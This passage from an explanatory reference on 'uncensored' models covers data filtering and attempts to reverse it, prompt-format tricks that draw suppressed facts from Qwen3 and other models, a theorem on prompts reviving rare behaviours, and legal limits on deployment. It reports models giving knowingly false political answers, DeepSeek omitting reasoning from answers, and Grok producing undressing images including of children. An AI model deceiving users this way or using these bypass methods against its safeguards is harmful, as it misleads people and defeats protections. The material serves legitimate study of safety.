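The main body of training text went through a crude filter that discarded every document containing at least two terms from the researchers' list, or 8.42% of all documents. For the final stage of training, which uses more specialised text, the researchers tried both this filter and a gentler one that used a classifier to check suspicious documents. The gentler filter removed about 5% of the documents at that stage, compared with about 9% for the original.

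The standard test of what the models had learned has four choices per question, so guessing should give 25%, but EleutherAI found that always picking the longest answer gave 46%. The researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, leaving 868. They also made a harder version that hid the choices and measured the probability a model assigned to each possible answer. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

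The paper reports no loss of unrelated abilities, but a summary from EleutherAI says that using the crude filter throughout slightly lowered scores on a broad exam of general knowledge. The researchers saw no notable loss when they used the gentler filter in the final stage. They had expected removing a tenth of the training data to do more damage.

The researchers then tried to teach the missing material back. They trained the finished models on scientific papers related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one. For comparison, the researchers tested circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of an unwanted subject. Each safeguard worked where the other failed:

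| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on harmless encyclopedia text | Held | Failed quickly |
| Further training on papers about biological threats | Weakened, but stayed below the unfiltered model's score | Failed quickly |
| Relevant text supplied with the question | Failed | Held |
| Further training and supplied text together | Failed | Failed |

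A model with both safeguards held up against each kind of attack separately, but not against the combination in the last row.

### How much protection this gives

EleutherAI doesn't claim that filtered models can resist unlimited training. It concedes that 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the amount used in the models' original training, is not very much. The attack took less than a day on two processors. Anyone who can run a hundred training steps could probably run many more.

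Such a person may lack suitable text. EleutherAI already had a collection of papers that experts had sorted, and creating it and related tests had cost more than $200,000. Someone with worse intentions would need to find and sort more dangerous material without attracting attention. Filtering therefore offers some protection against people who don't have the right data, and much less against a well-funded group of biologists.

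These results may also understate what an attacker could do. The models were weak for their size, and the tests consisted of harmless questions about background knowledge. EleutherAI accepts that other methods would probably extract more from its models than the methods it used.

Training a model on false information was less effective than leaving material out. The researchers mixed deliberately incorrect biology into the training text, expecting it to add protection, but it did not reliably do so and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false documents still taught the models to recognise biological language, which helped them guess.

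### Knowledge supplied with the question

The biggest weakness of filtering training data is that a model can still use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. EleutherAI's filtered models scored nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt included the relevant scientific abstract.

Many assistants can now search the web, so a model with no biology in its weights might find a paper online and explain it to the user. EleutherAI replies that the model adds little when a person could easily find the same information without it. That is reasonable for simple facts, but a paper may be easy to find and still too technical for the reader.

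The experiment doesn't show which of these matters more. The researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so a good score shows that a filtered model can read a paragraph and pick out the answer. Helping an untrained person carry out a complicated procedure would be much harder, and might require the background knowledge that the filter removed.

The same weakness could be useful in a hosted model. A provider could filter a subject out of the model and keep the missing information in a separate database that only trusted users could search. Rathi and Radford propose a similar arrangement, with a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for approved users. They found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could teach the missing material to a copy of the filtered model with fairly little extra training,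 instead of training a second model from the beginning. Either arrangement would vary k between users, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber programs mainly change w.

### Tests from 2026

Two later projects used smaller models than EleutherAI's but studied questions it had left open, including how the effect of filtering changes as models grow. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, filtering had a stronger effect on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarises this result and EleutherAI's as showing that undoing a data filter takes orders of magnitude more computation than undoing post-training.

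If the trend continued, filtering would work even better on commercial models. But these are far larger than any model in the experiments, and greater size might eventually make filtering less effective. A model that has learned a great deal of chemistry and ordinary biology might be able to infer some of the missing facts. Experiments on small models provide little evidence about whether this would happen.

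Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested whether a developer could make knowledge harder to restore than by leaving the text out of training. They alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then fine-tuned the model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. For a model with a billion weights, this took more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone.

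That is a large improvement, though stronger suppression can make the model worse at text the developer wants to keep. Glarou and Jaggi found that this trade-off improved as their models grew. But a developer suppressing a narrow part of biology would have to avoid damaging the medical knowledge that most users want.

### Image and protein generators

In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2, an open-weight image generator, after filtering sexual images out of its training data. Users soon complained that it was bad at drawing people. The filter had also removed many nonsexual pictures of people. Within weeks, the company released version 2.1, which it had trained further with a looser filter.

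This case differs from EleutherAI's in two ways. First, the filter also made the model worse at drawing bodies, which users cared about, because image generators learn to draw bodies from pictures of them. Second, the missing material was easy to replace. Sorting scientific papers about pathogens takes experts, but anyone can collect and recognise nude photographs. How long a filter's effect lasts seems to depend partly on how hard the removed material is to find.

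Image generators are also generally easier to alter than language models. Sokhansanj left them out of the 2025 study partly because they tend to have far fewer weights, so people run and alter them at home much more often. The study describes their use for pornography and fraudulent deepfakes as routine. Stability AI's filtering in 2022 did not prevent open-weight generators in general from producing sexual images.

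It is harder to say how well the safeguards of current image models work. *Open Models, Open Risks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most studies of attempts to bypass them have used a few well-known models under laboratory conditions. Their results may be a poor guide to the many altered versions that people download.

Developers have also relied on filtering for biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences and can generate new ones. Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the open version of ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins. In October 2026, it was still an open question whether the findings about language models apply to biological models, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Viral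 sequences are probably easy to separate from other data, but they may also be easy for someone else to put back because they are available in public databases.

### Consequences for the word "uncensored"

Under the first meaning set out earlier, a fully uncensored model never refuses. Some altered models come close, and the most compliant one in Sokhansanj's study answered nearly every request. But even answering all 50 requests wouldn't establish that a model never refuses. A model that refused 6% of requests would still have about a 5% chance of answering all 50, because 0.94⁵⁰ is about 0.05. The average altered model complied with 80% of requests, so it clearly doesn't qualify.

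The third meaning requires that no one has deliberately made certain content less likely. Read literally, this is a condition on a model's history, which later training cannot change. A more useful reading requires that the probabilities return to what they would have been without the developer's intervention. Removing refusals may not achieve this, since some of the measures that Agnihotri and colleagues tested survived an edit aimed at refusals.

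Checking this would also require an untouched version of the same model. The flinch test lacked one, and a hobbyist who alters a company's finished assistant usually doesn't have one either.

EleutherAI suspects that filtering training documents works on precise facts because they appear in only a small share of those documents. Filtering does much less to prevent a model from writing toxic text or going along with a harmful request, because these tendencies don't depend on particular facts. If that is right, the novelist should be able to get her murder scene from an altered model, and fine-tuning on violent fiction should make it more graphic. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and llmmadness's failure to restore charged words by fine-tuning is slight evidence against it.

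The fourth meaning requires that no one has deliberately withheld knowledge from the model. Removing refusals does not restore withheld knowledge. Further training can restore some of it, easily for nude images and with more difficulty for specialised biology. A user can also supply the missing information herself, which may get her the answer she wants, but she has to find it first, and the model itself still lacks it.

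Filters can also remove much more than their designers intended. EleutherAI filtered out 8.42% of a collection of over 400 million documents. That is more than 30 million documents, most of which probably had nothing to do with weapons. The filter could have removed a document about the history of plague just because it used two of the listed terms.

Other filters might have less defensible aims. *Position* (2026), which argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, points out that a keyword list can remove particular facts or historical events. Filters that use a language model can remove whole viewpoints, though they take more skill to build. Someone who filters a public collection of text can affect every model trained on it without their developers knowing. A developer could then honestly say that it had withheld nothing, but its model would still fail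 the fourth meaning. Fine-tuning would help little, because neither the developer nor the users would know which text to put back.

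## What a change of prompt structure can reveal

Some models give a different account of the same event when a user changes only the form of the prompt, without fine-tuning the model's weights.

### What the chat template does

A base model has not learned the chat template, which marks who is speaking. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3 base model produced gibberish when prompted in chat format. The convention that "I" is the user and "you" is the model also comes from post-training, according to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026). Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller difference. The base models end their output with a general end-of-text marker, while the assistants use one that closes their turn in the conversation.

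Since an assistant learns the template and most of its restrictions from the same example conversations, the restrictions may depend on the template. According to the title of a 2025 paper by Leong and colleagues, cited in *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026), safety mechanisms "tend to be anchored in the template region". *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training a Llama assistant on another model's answers. The assistant became more useful and less safe, and both changes happened faster when the training used the chat template. Restrictions depend only partly on the template, though, because base models also refuse some requests.

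Suppose a student wants to know what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. She can ask an assistant, or she can give the same model the opening of an encyclopedia article about the protests and let it continue. If x is her question, t the chat template and d the surrounding document, the possible answers have probabilities

p(y | t, x) in the first case and p(y | d, x) in the second

When prompted as an assistant, a model tends to write what its developer trained it to say, but when prompted to continue a text, the same weights tend to produce what encyclopedias contain. The two answers may contradict each other if the developer trained the model to avoid or distort the subject.

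When Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was asked, as an assistant, how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, it answered that the Chinese government had always protected them. When the same question appeared in a document for it to continue, the model wrote about restrictions on the Uyghur language in schools and a decline in religious and cultural practices.

### Suppressed facts in Qwen3

The Xinjiang example comes from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., March 2026). Political censorship suits this kind of experiment because the true answers are public, so researchers can check a model's answers against them.

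The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen protests, the Falun Gong religious movement, Tibet and COVID. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and another model graded the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the worst scores, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 to test them. Refusals got a middling grade, so this selection favoured questions the model answered falsely over ones it always declined.

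To establish the correct answers, they sampled 20 responses per question from GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship. They split the responses into single facts, checked these with a Google model, and dropped any that appeared fewer than three times, which left more than 1,500 facts. The Google model then graded each Qwen answer by how many of these facts it stated or contradicted, and gave it an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness.

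In ordinary chat, Qwen3-32B refused only 6.4% of the time, but 36.6% of its responses contradicted at least one fact, so counting refusals would again have missed most of the censorship. These percentages are weak evidence of how Qwen3 handles politics in general, because the researchers picked the questions it answered worst.

A false answer alone doesn't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or has been trained to suppress it. Over ten ordinary answers to each question, Qwen3-32B stated 68.8% of the facts correctly more often than it contradicted them. It probably couldn't do this by luck with facts as specific as who drafted a particular manifesto. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge and that its training suppresses it.

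Alternatively, Qwen3 may have learned both accounts in pretraining, one from Chinese state media and one from elsewhere, without anyone training it to prefer the first. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides some evidence against this. In Qwen2.5, an earlier generation, the internal activity of the base model and the assistant differed sharply on subjects sensitive in China. A Llama 2 pair showed no such difference. This fits a change made in post-training, though the comparison can't show whether Alibaba intended it.

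The suppression is also selective. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion weights that strongly preferred a true statement about the army's attack on the Tiananmen protesters to several false ones. The same model preferred a false statement about whether China censors discussion of the massacre today.

### Which changes helped

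Casademunt and colleagues compared several ways of getting more truthful answers, some of which changed the weights or the model's internal activity and some only the prompt. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen3 model that also handles images:

| Method | Honesty score, Qwen3-32B | Responses with a contradicted fact | Honesty score, smaller model | Responses with a contradicted fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
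| Ordinary chat | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| Fine-tuning on honest answers about other subjects | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| Earlier truthful answers placed in the conversation | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| Document to continue, no chat template | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 3.9% | 94.0 | 3.9% |

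Dropping the chat template cut the share of responses with a contradicted fact by more than half in the larger model and by about a third in the smaller one. None of the methods supplied facts about the censored subjects, so the additional facts must have come from the models themselves. No method eliminated the falsehoods. The gap to GPT-4.1 mini probably looks a little wider than it is, because the researchers took their list of facts from that model's answers.

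The table doesn't show that the template caused the censorship, because the document that replaced it also described the setting as censored and introduced an unbiased second speaker, which the researchers found very effective. A fair test of the template would use the same description with and without the chat markers.

Two other results count against a simple explanation. When the researchers kept the chat template but had the model write the user's side of the conversation, Qwen3-32B's score fell to 37.9, so getting it out of the assistant's role wasn't enough. The method that worked best for Qwen3-32B also kept the template, but placed the model's own answers on unrelated subjects earlier in the conversation. Even random chat exchanges helped, and the researchers suggest that the censorship training may not carry over well from single questions to long conversations.

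The censorship seems to depend on how closely a prompt resembles the ones in training. The relevant similarities include the template, the length of the conversation and the apparent speaker.

### Whether a model can judge its own answers

The researchers also gave each model its own earlier answers and asked whether they were accurate. They left out answers that were hard to classify as true or false. The scores below average the share of false answers that the model caught and the share of true answers that it accepted, so guessing would give 50%:

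| Who judged, and how | Answers from Qwen3-32B | Answers from the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, told that another model wrote the answer | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same model, asked to admit errors in its last answer | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |

Qwen3-32B was therefore almost as good as an uncensored model at detecting its own false statements, as long as it treated them as someone else's. This is probably the study's best evidence that the model had the knowledge all along.

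The smaller model did worse than guessing when the researchers asked it to identify errors in its own answers. It flagged 51.6% of its true answers and only 20.5% of its false ones. When the researchers presented the same false answers as another model's work, it flagged 95.5% of them. A user may therefore learn less by asking a chatbot whether its last answer was true than by pasting that answer into a new conversation to check it.

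### How far the results carry over

Casademunt and colleagues repeated the two best prompting methods on three much larger open-weight models. DeepSeek-R1's honesty score rose from 15.3 in ordinary chat to 82.6 without the template and 76.9 with earlier answers in the conversation. The scores for Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion weights, were 27.1, 75.6 and 50.5, in the same order. MiniMax-M2.5's score rose from 26.9 to 74.6 with earlier answers. Over ten attempts without the template, its answers included 91.7% of the facts, compared with 41.3% in ordinary chat.

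These gains are larger than those for Qwen3-32B, so the effect isn't limited to small or weak models. But we shouldn't expect it in every Chinese model. According to the researchers' online summary of *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, GLM, MiMo and Kimi scored high in ordinary chat, although Kimi showed some signs of censorship.

The study doesn't show that the same changes would work on refusals of dangerous requests. The researchers left out questions that Qwen3 always declined, where they expected editing out refusals to work best. Developers may also train a model much harder against helping with weapons than against discussing Tibet.

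### What the original prompt format cannot restore

In *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the psychologist Zhicheng Lin argues that post-training changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, rather than putting a detachable filter around a neutral core. On this account, an assistant run without its chat template is not simply the base model again.

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, tested this with facts that nobody would censor, such as the areas of lakes. They gave a model a few completed sentences about other lakes, then an unfinished one to complete. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure. The base version of Google's 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 got 88 of 100 areas right. The assistant version got 59 right in chat and 58 when given the same unfinished sentences as the base model.

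So the base model's format didn't narrow the gap. Khalil and Mourad say the assistant forgot facts, which may be too strong. In 8 to 12 attempts per question, the assistant gave the right figure at least once for 69% of the areas, compared with 95% for the base model, and it might have produced some of the missing figures with more attempts. The loss was also smaller for Gemma 2, the previous generation, at only 8 points for a model of the same size.

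A change of format can uncover an answer that training has made unlikely, but it doesn't return the model to its state before post-training, and the resulting text isn't the model's real opinion. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) reports that post-training raised the share of neutral answers about politics from 3.1% to 22.1% in a Gemma model and from 5.1% to 16.2% in a Qwen model. The base models were less neutral, but that doesn't make them more truthful. A base model given the first paragraph of a party newspaper will probably continue in the same style.

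### A theoretical limit on training behaviour away

Results like these may be hard for developers to avoid. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a behaviour rarer but doesn't eliminate it, some prompt can still bring it back. The rarer the behaviour, the longer that prompt may have to be.

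They treat a model as a mixture of two parts, one that shows the unwanted behaviour and one that doesn't. Training lowers the starting weight of the first part, α. A prompt then shifts the balance towards whichever part would have been more likely to produce that prompt:

odds of the unwanted part = α ÷ (1 − α) × L

Here L is the probability of the prompt under the unwanted part divided by its probability under the other part. The theorem applies whether the unwanted behaviour is bad or good. In a censored model, the unwanted behaviour could be writing like an encyclopedia. Suppose α is 0.001 and each sentence of an encyclopedia article is ten times as likely under the encyclopedic part. After three such sentences, the odds are about even, and after five, the encyclopedic part has about 99% of the weight. If the behaviour were another thousand times rarer, the prompt would need only three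 more sentences.

The proof's two main assumptions are that the unwanted part keeps behaving in the unwanted way whatever the prompt contains, and that the two parts remain distinguishable by at least a minimum amount as the text gets longer. Nobody can extract these parts from a real model to check this. In their experiments on Llama 2, Wolf and colleagues replaced the unwanted part with a model fine-tuned to show the unwanted behaviour. A few sentences were enough to change the original model's answers, in rough agreement with the theory, but the behaviours were mild, such as expressing anti-immigration views.

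The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, not a long and correct set of instructions. A limit on prompt length could block the prompt that the theorem guarantees. According to the theorem, hidden instructions from the provider can't rule out such a prompt, but they make it longer. In the Llama 2 experiment, they delayed the change by about one sentence.

The argument also applies in reverse. If someone fine-tunes a model until it almost never refuses, refusing becomes the rare behaviour, and on the same assumptions some prompt will bring it back. A model that never refuses any request, the first of the four meanings of "fully uncensored", would then be as hard to make as one that always refuses when its developer wants it to.

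### What a prompt cannot do

The theorem's proof needs a part of the model that reliably shows the behaviour, so the theorem doesn't imply that the right prompt can get anything out of a model. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any sentence, including the correct answer to a question it knows nothing about, but that doesn't meet the proof's requirement. A model that never learned the area of a lake has no part that reliably states it. The same goes for a subject that a developer kept out of the training data.

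Changing the prompt structure also doesn't directly affect the systems around a hosted model. The student who downloads Qwen3 controls the whole input and can leave out the template, but in an ordinary chat app, the provider's software adds it after she presses send. Even if she found a wording that made the model write a truthful answer, a classifier could still block it.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Chinese developers restrict models through both training and filters on hosted services. An outsider who tests only the hosted version may struggle to tell which one caused a refusal or omission. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek-R1 through the company's own service, found few outright refusals. It also found final answers that left out material from the model's reasoning, especially when prompts mentioned the Chinese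 government or called for collective action.

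## Limits that law and business place on deployed models

The law treats running a model privately differently from offering it to other people. Someone who uses an image generator alone on his own computer is mostly subject to criminal law, which covers what he makes with it. If he puts it on a public website, he may also have to build in safeguards, meet a hosting company's requirements and find a payment processor willing to serve him. An unrestricted model could therefore exist on his computer even if he could not lawfully offer it to others.

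Suppose two friends download an open-weight image generator that can draw nude bodies and copy faces from photographs. They add no filter and charge visitors to use it.

### The EU's two new bans

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two bans to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The first covers systems that produce or alter realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second covers systems that produce or alter child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

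A company that releases a system breaks these bans in only two cases:

1. It intends the system to produce the forbidden material.
2. The material is a foreseeable and repeatable result that takes no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

The friends never intended their website for abuse, so the first case doesn't apply. The second probably does, because some visitors would predictably misuse an unfiltered generator that copies faces. The AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, are for banned practices like this one.

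The European Union's examples of suitable safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, restricting use and detecting abuse. These cover most of the layers described at the start of this reference. The friends can choose among the safeguards. A generator with no outside filter could comply if its training made the forbidden images unlikely enough, and one that never refuses could comply if it had never learned to draw them. But each choice rules out at least one of the four meanings of "fully uncensored". The law in effect requires some deliberate restriction in a general-purpose image generator on the EU market.

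The regulation is less clear about how well the restriction has to work. Safeguards must "reliably prevent" the material, but the introductory text also accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, and the regulation sets no numerical threshold for either. If safeguards let through one forbidden image in every 100,000 images generated, a service that makes a million images a day produces ten forbidden ones daily. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether that is sufficient.

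The bans also don't cover adult nudity when nobody is identifiable, cartoonish bodies, or swimwear pictures that leave intimate parts covered. A system intended for explicit pictures of real adults can stay on the market if it reliably collects their consent. AlgorithmWatch had asked the EU to make collecting consent mandatory in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026). The novelist's murder scene is still allowed, since a written story is not an image, a video or a recording.

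A business that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it does so in order to make the forbidden material. Making it by accident is not a breach, and neither is using a badly protected system for lawful work. The AI Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal reasons, but they still face criminal law, which in many countries already punishes making or sharing such images.

The law is less clear for hobbyists who publish altered weights for free. The AI Act exempts much open-source software, but not from its bans. However, the duties on release apply to AI systems supplied in the course of commercial activity, and a file of weights on a sharing site may be neither a complete system nor commercial. The EU also accepts that how someone released a system affects what corrections are reasonable afterwards, presumably because nobody can recall a downloaded file. A company that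 publishes weights as part of its business has a weaker case for avoiding these duties. Since the download doesn't include the company's filters, it has good reason to build safeguards into the data and the training.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, another law firm's summary, explains that the bans were not in the European Commission's proposal of November 2025. EU governments added them only later, in March 2026, and the European Parliament added a similar one. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, calls the bans rushed. It also points out a gap in the new law, which still lets companies export AI systems that they may not sell inside the EU.

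### The UK offence

In Britain, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so a file of model weights made for that purpose seems to qualify. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and if a company commits the offence, officers who consented to it are also guilty.

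In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government explains that offenders train ordinary image models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the altered models. The abuse images were already illegal, but the models were not. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online, found a page linking to models made to imitate 128 named victims. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, which the government describes as an increase of 26,385%. The total is more informative than the growth rate, which implies only 13 videos the year before.

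The government promises that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", and the wording mostly supports this. A company that makes a general image model has not made it to create abuse images, even if a criminal later uses it that way. Someone who removes the safeguards from a general model and publishes it for all uses is less clearly protected. A prosecutor would have to show that the person adapted the model at least partly to create abuse images, and it is unclear how courts will treat such a person.

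The two friends' position in Britain is therefore nearly the reverse of their position in the EU. Carelessness could be enough to break the EU ban but probably not to commit the UK offence. However, the UK offence covers private possession, so someone who keeps a model made for this purpose on a laptop would commit a crime even if they never shared or ran it.

| | EU bans | UK offence |
|---|---|---|
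| Developer | Must not release a system intended for the material, or one that foreseeably produces it without adequate safeguards | Must not make or adapt a tool for this use |
| Host of other people's files | Not the main target, unless it also provides or uses the system | Not liable if it didn't know what it stored and removes it promptly on finding out |
| Application maker | Has a developer's duties if it releases the system under its own name | Must not supply a service made or adapted for this use |
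| User | Must not use a system for this purpose; purely personal use falls to criminal law | Must not possess such a tool, even privately |

The offence was not yet in force when the UK's legislation website last updated its text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* in August. Parliament passed the Act on 29 April, but ministers choose when each part begins, and they had set no date for this one. A first group of provisions took effect on 29 June. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police, lists among them measures on "purported intimate image generators", which concern pictures of adults. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Act also creates a duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours.

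### When a safety test is a crime

Many of the results in earlier sections come from researchers who sent a model forbidden requests and counted how often it answered. Using this method to test whether a model will generate child abuse images can be a crime, because if the safeguard fails, the tester has made an illegal image.

By a standard rule of thumb, a tester who sees no failures in n attempts can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that a safeguard fails less than once in 100,000 attempts would take about 300,000 attempts without a failure. No responsible company would let its staff run such a test without legal protection, but without testing, it can't know how well its safeguard works.

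The UK's answer is a Technology Testing Defence, which lets ministers make regulations allowing chosen organisations to hold and test such models for a proper purpose, for example to find out what a model can do before criminals use it. The Home Office minister Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, listed extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images as further subjects for testing. MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) names the Internet Watch Foundation as a possible tester.

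Suppose that ministers authorise the foundation, and one of its analysts gets a new model to produce an abuse image. The analyst has a defence, but a doctoral student who gets the same image from the same model with the same request has committed a crime, even though both wanted to report the fault. The Act itself provides defences for criminal investigators, the intelligence services and the communications regulator Ofcom, but not for researchers in general. The testing defence depends on regulations, so it protects nobody until ministers have made them.

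Offenders could easily abuse a defence open to anyone who claimed to be doing research, so it makes sense to name the testers in advance. However, few people can then check the results. When Morgin.ai published its flinch test, outsiders could criticise the method and run the test themselves. By contrast, if an image model is said to reliably refuse to produce abuse images, outsiders will have to trust its developer and a handful of approved organisations.

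MLex describes the scheme as a new obligation on developers that gives testers the power to inspect models, but the government's factsheet describes only a permission for testers. A permission protects developers that want outside checks but doesn't force reluctant ones to open their models.

The EU's ban on child abuse material makes an exception where a member country's law recognises a defence, and the EU gives testing a system's compliance as an example. A company with laboratories in two member countries may therefore find that the same test is lawful in only one of them.

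### China's rules for public services

Chinese law covers far more subjects. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". The measures forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, along with obscenity, violence and false information. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register the algorithm.

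These duties apply only to those who offer a service to the public in mainland China. A company or research institute that develops a model without offering such a service is exempt. Chinese law thus explicitly distinguishes private use from public service, at least in these rules.

A provider that finds illegal output has to stop it, report it and correct the problem, and the measures name further training of the model as one way to correct it. Further training changes the weights, and anyone who downloads them gets those changes. The student who downloaded Qwen3 to ask about Tiananmen Square may live where no law restricts the answer, but her model still comes from a company that has to satisfy Chinese regulators. The law gives Alibaba an obvious reason to train a model to give false answers, though this doesn't prove that it caused Qwen3's.

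### Hosts, licences, app stores and payment firms

Businesses also restrict models that no law forbids. People who sell access to a model built on someone else's weights usually need a company to store their files, a licence for the weights, a way to reach customers and a way to charge them. Any company that provides one of these can refuse.

Licences look like the weakest of these controls. Recent versions of Meta's policy for its Llama models forbid users from removing the safety measures. Yet 10a Labs found that Llama accounted for 52% of the uncensored entries built on identified Western models. Some of those came from versions without that clause, but Meta would still have to pursue hundreds of makers, many of them anonymous. Other developers don't try to restrict use this way. Mistral AI, for example, released its Small 3 model under a standard open-source licence with no limits on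 content.

A host can act faster by deleting files. After 10a Labs had collected its data, one account with 936 compressed copies of uncensored models disappeared from the largest model-sharing site. 10a Labs doesn't explain who removed it or why. It argues that such removals do little, since each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies, often on other people's accounts. But three accounts had made 52% of all the copies, so a host that wanted to reduce the supply could start with those.

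App stores control which apps reach most phones. Apple bans overtly sexual or pornographic material from its store, and Google requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results. Developers can avoid both rules by offering their model only through a website, but payment processors' rules are harder to avoid. In May 2025, two restrictions took effect at Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, without a court order. The site lost its card payments because its processor would not accept explicit AI images, and it banned models made to imitate real people.

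### Venice.ai

Some companies advertise their models as having few restrictions. Venice.ai paid Eric Hartford, who created the Dolphin models, to produce a less restricted version of a Mistral language model with 24 billion parameters. The company claims this model refuses 2.2% of the requests that other models would censor.

That figure comes from Venice itself and depends on which requests the company chose. Taken at face value, it is far below the roughly 20% that Sokhansanj's altered models failed to answer, though the two tests were different. But if each request has a 2.2% chance of refusal, someone who makes 50 requests has about a 67% chance of being refused at least once, because 0.978⁵⁰ is about 0.33.

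The "uncensored" label also describes only part of what Venice sells. 10a Labs counted 144 models in Venice's catalogue, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini. Venice can't remove refusals from models whose weights it doesn't hold, so a customer who picks Claude still gets Claude's restrictions.

Venice also sells image generators for explicit content, and a language model's refusal rate provides no information about them. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a system in the EU, wherever it is based. If Venice serves European customers, it will need adequate safeguards against both kinds of forbidden image from 2 December, regardless of its advertising. However, other people have already republished the commissioned language model 73 times, so anyone who dislikes the rules on Venice's website can run a copy at home.

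### Grok in January 2026

xAI's Grok was among the most permissive of the major models in the political tests described earlier. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X, which belongs to xAI, began asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and it often complied. Some of the pictures showed children.

On 9 January the company limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. Subscribers could still make the same pictures, and the British government objected that X had turned an unlawful service into a premium one. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. X also said it would block users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal. The announcement did not cover the separate Grok app.

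Within a few days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Because these actions came so close together, it is hard to tell which threat mattered most. None of them required the new bans that EU governments proposed two months later, perhaps partly in response.

Under the last measure, the same request to the same model could produce a picture in one country and a refusal in another. The announcement gave no sign that the company had retrained Grok, so the model may have been as capable of making the pictures on 15 January as a week before.

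### Whether legal limits change the model

Hartford's supporters could use that last point to argue that laws bind people and don't change a model's abilities. If "uncensored" describes what a model can do, they might say, then a ban doesn't make a model any less uncensored, just as a speed limit doesn't make a car's engine less powerful.

This objection is right about models that already exist, because regulation doesn't alter a file on somebody's laptop. The EU's own test partly reflects this, since it holds a company responsible only for what its system does without significant technical modification. A model may meet the legal standard at release and still lose its safeguards when a hobbyist fine-tunes it.

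The comparison with a speed limit is much less convincing for models that companies have yet to train. The EU's list of safeguards includes cleaning the data and teaching refusals, both of which change the weights. A speed limit doesn't change engines, but emission rules have changed how manufacturers build them, and the new bans could similarly change how developers train models. Stability AI removed sexual images from its training data in 2022 without any such law. A developer facing a fine of 7% of its turnover has a stronger reason to do the same, even if customers complain that the model draws bodies badly.

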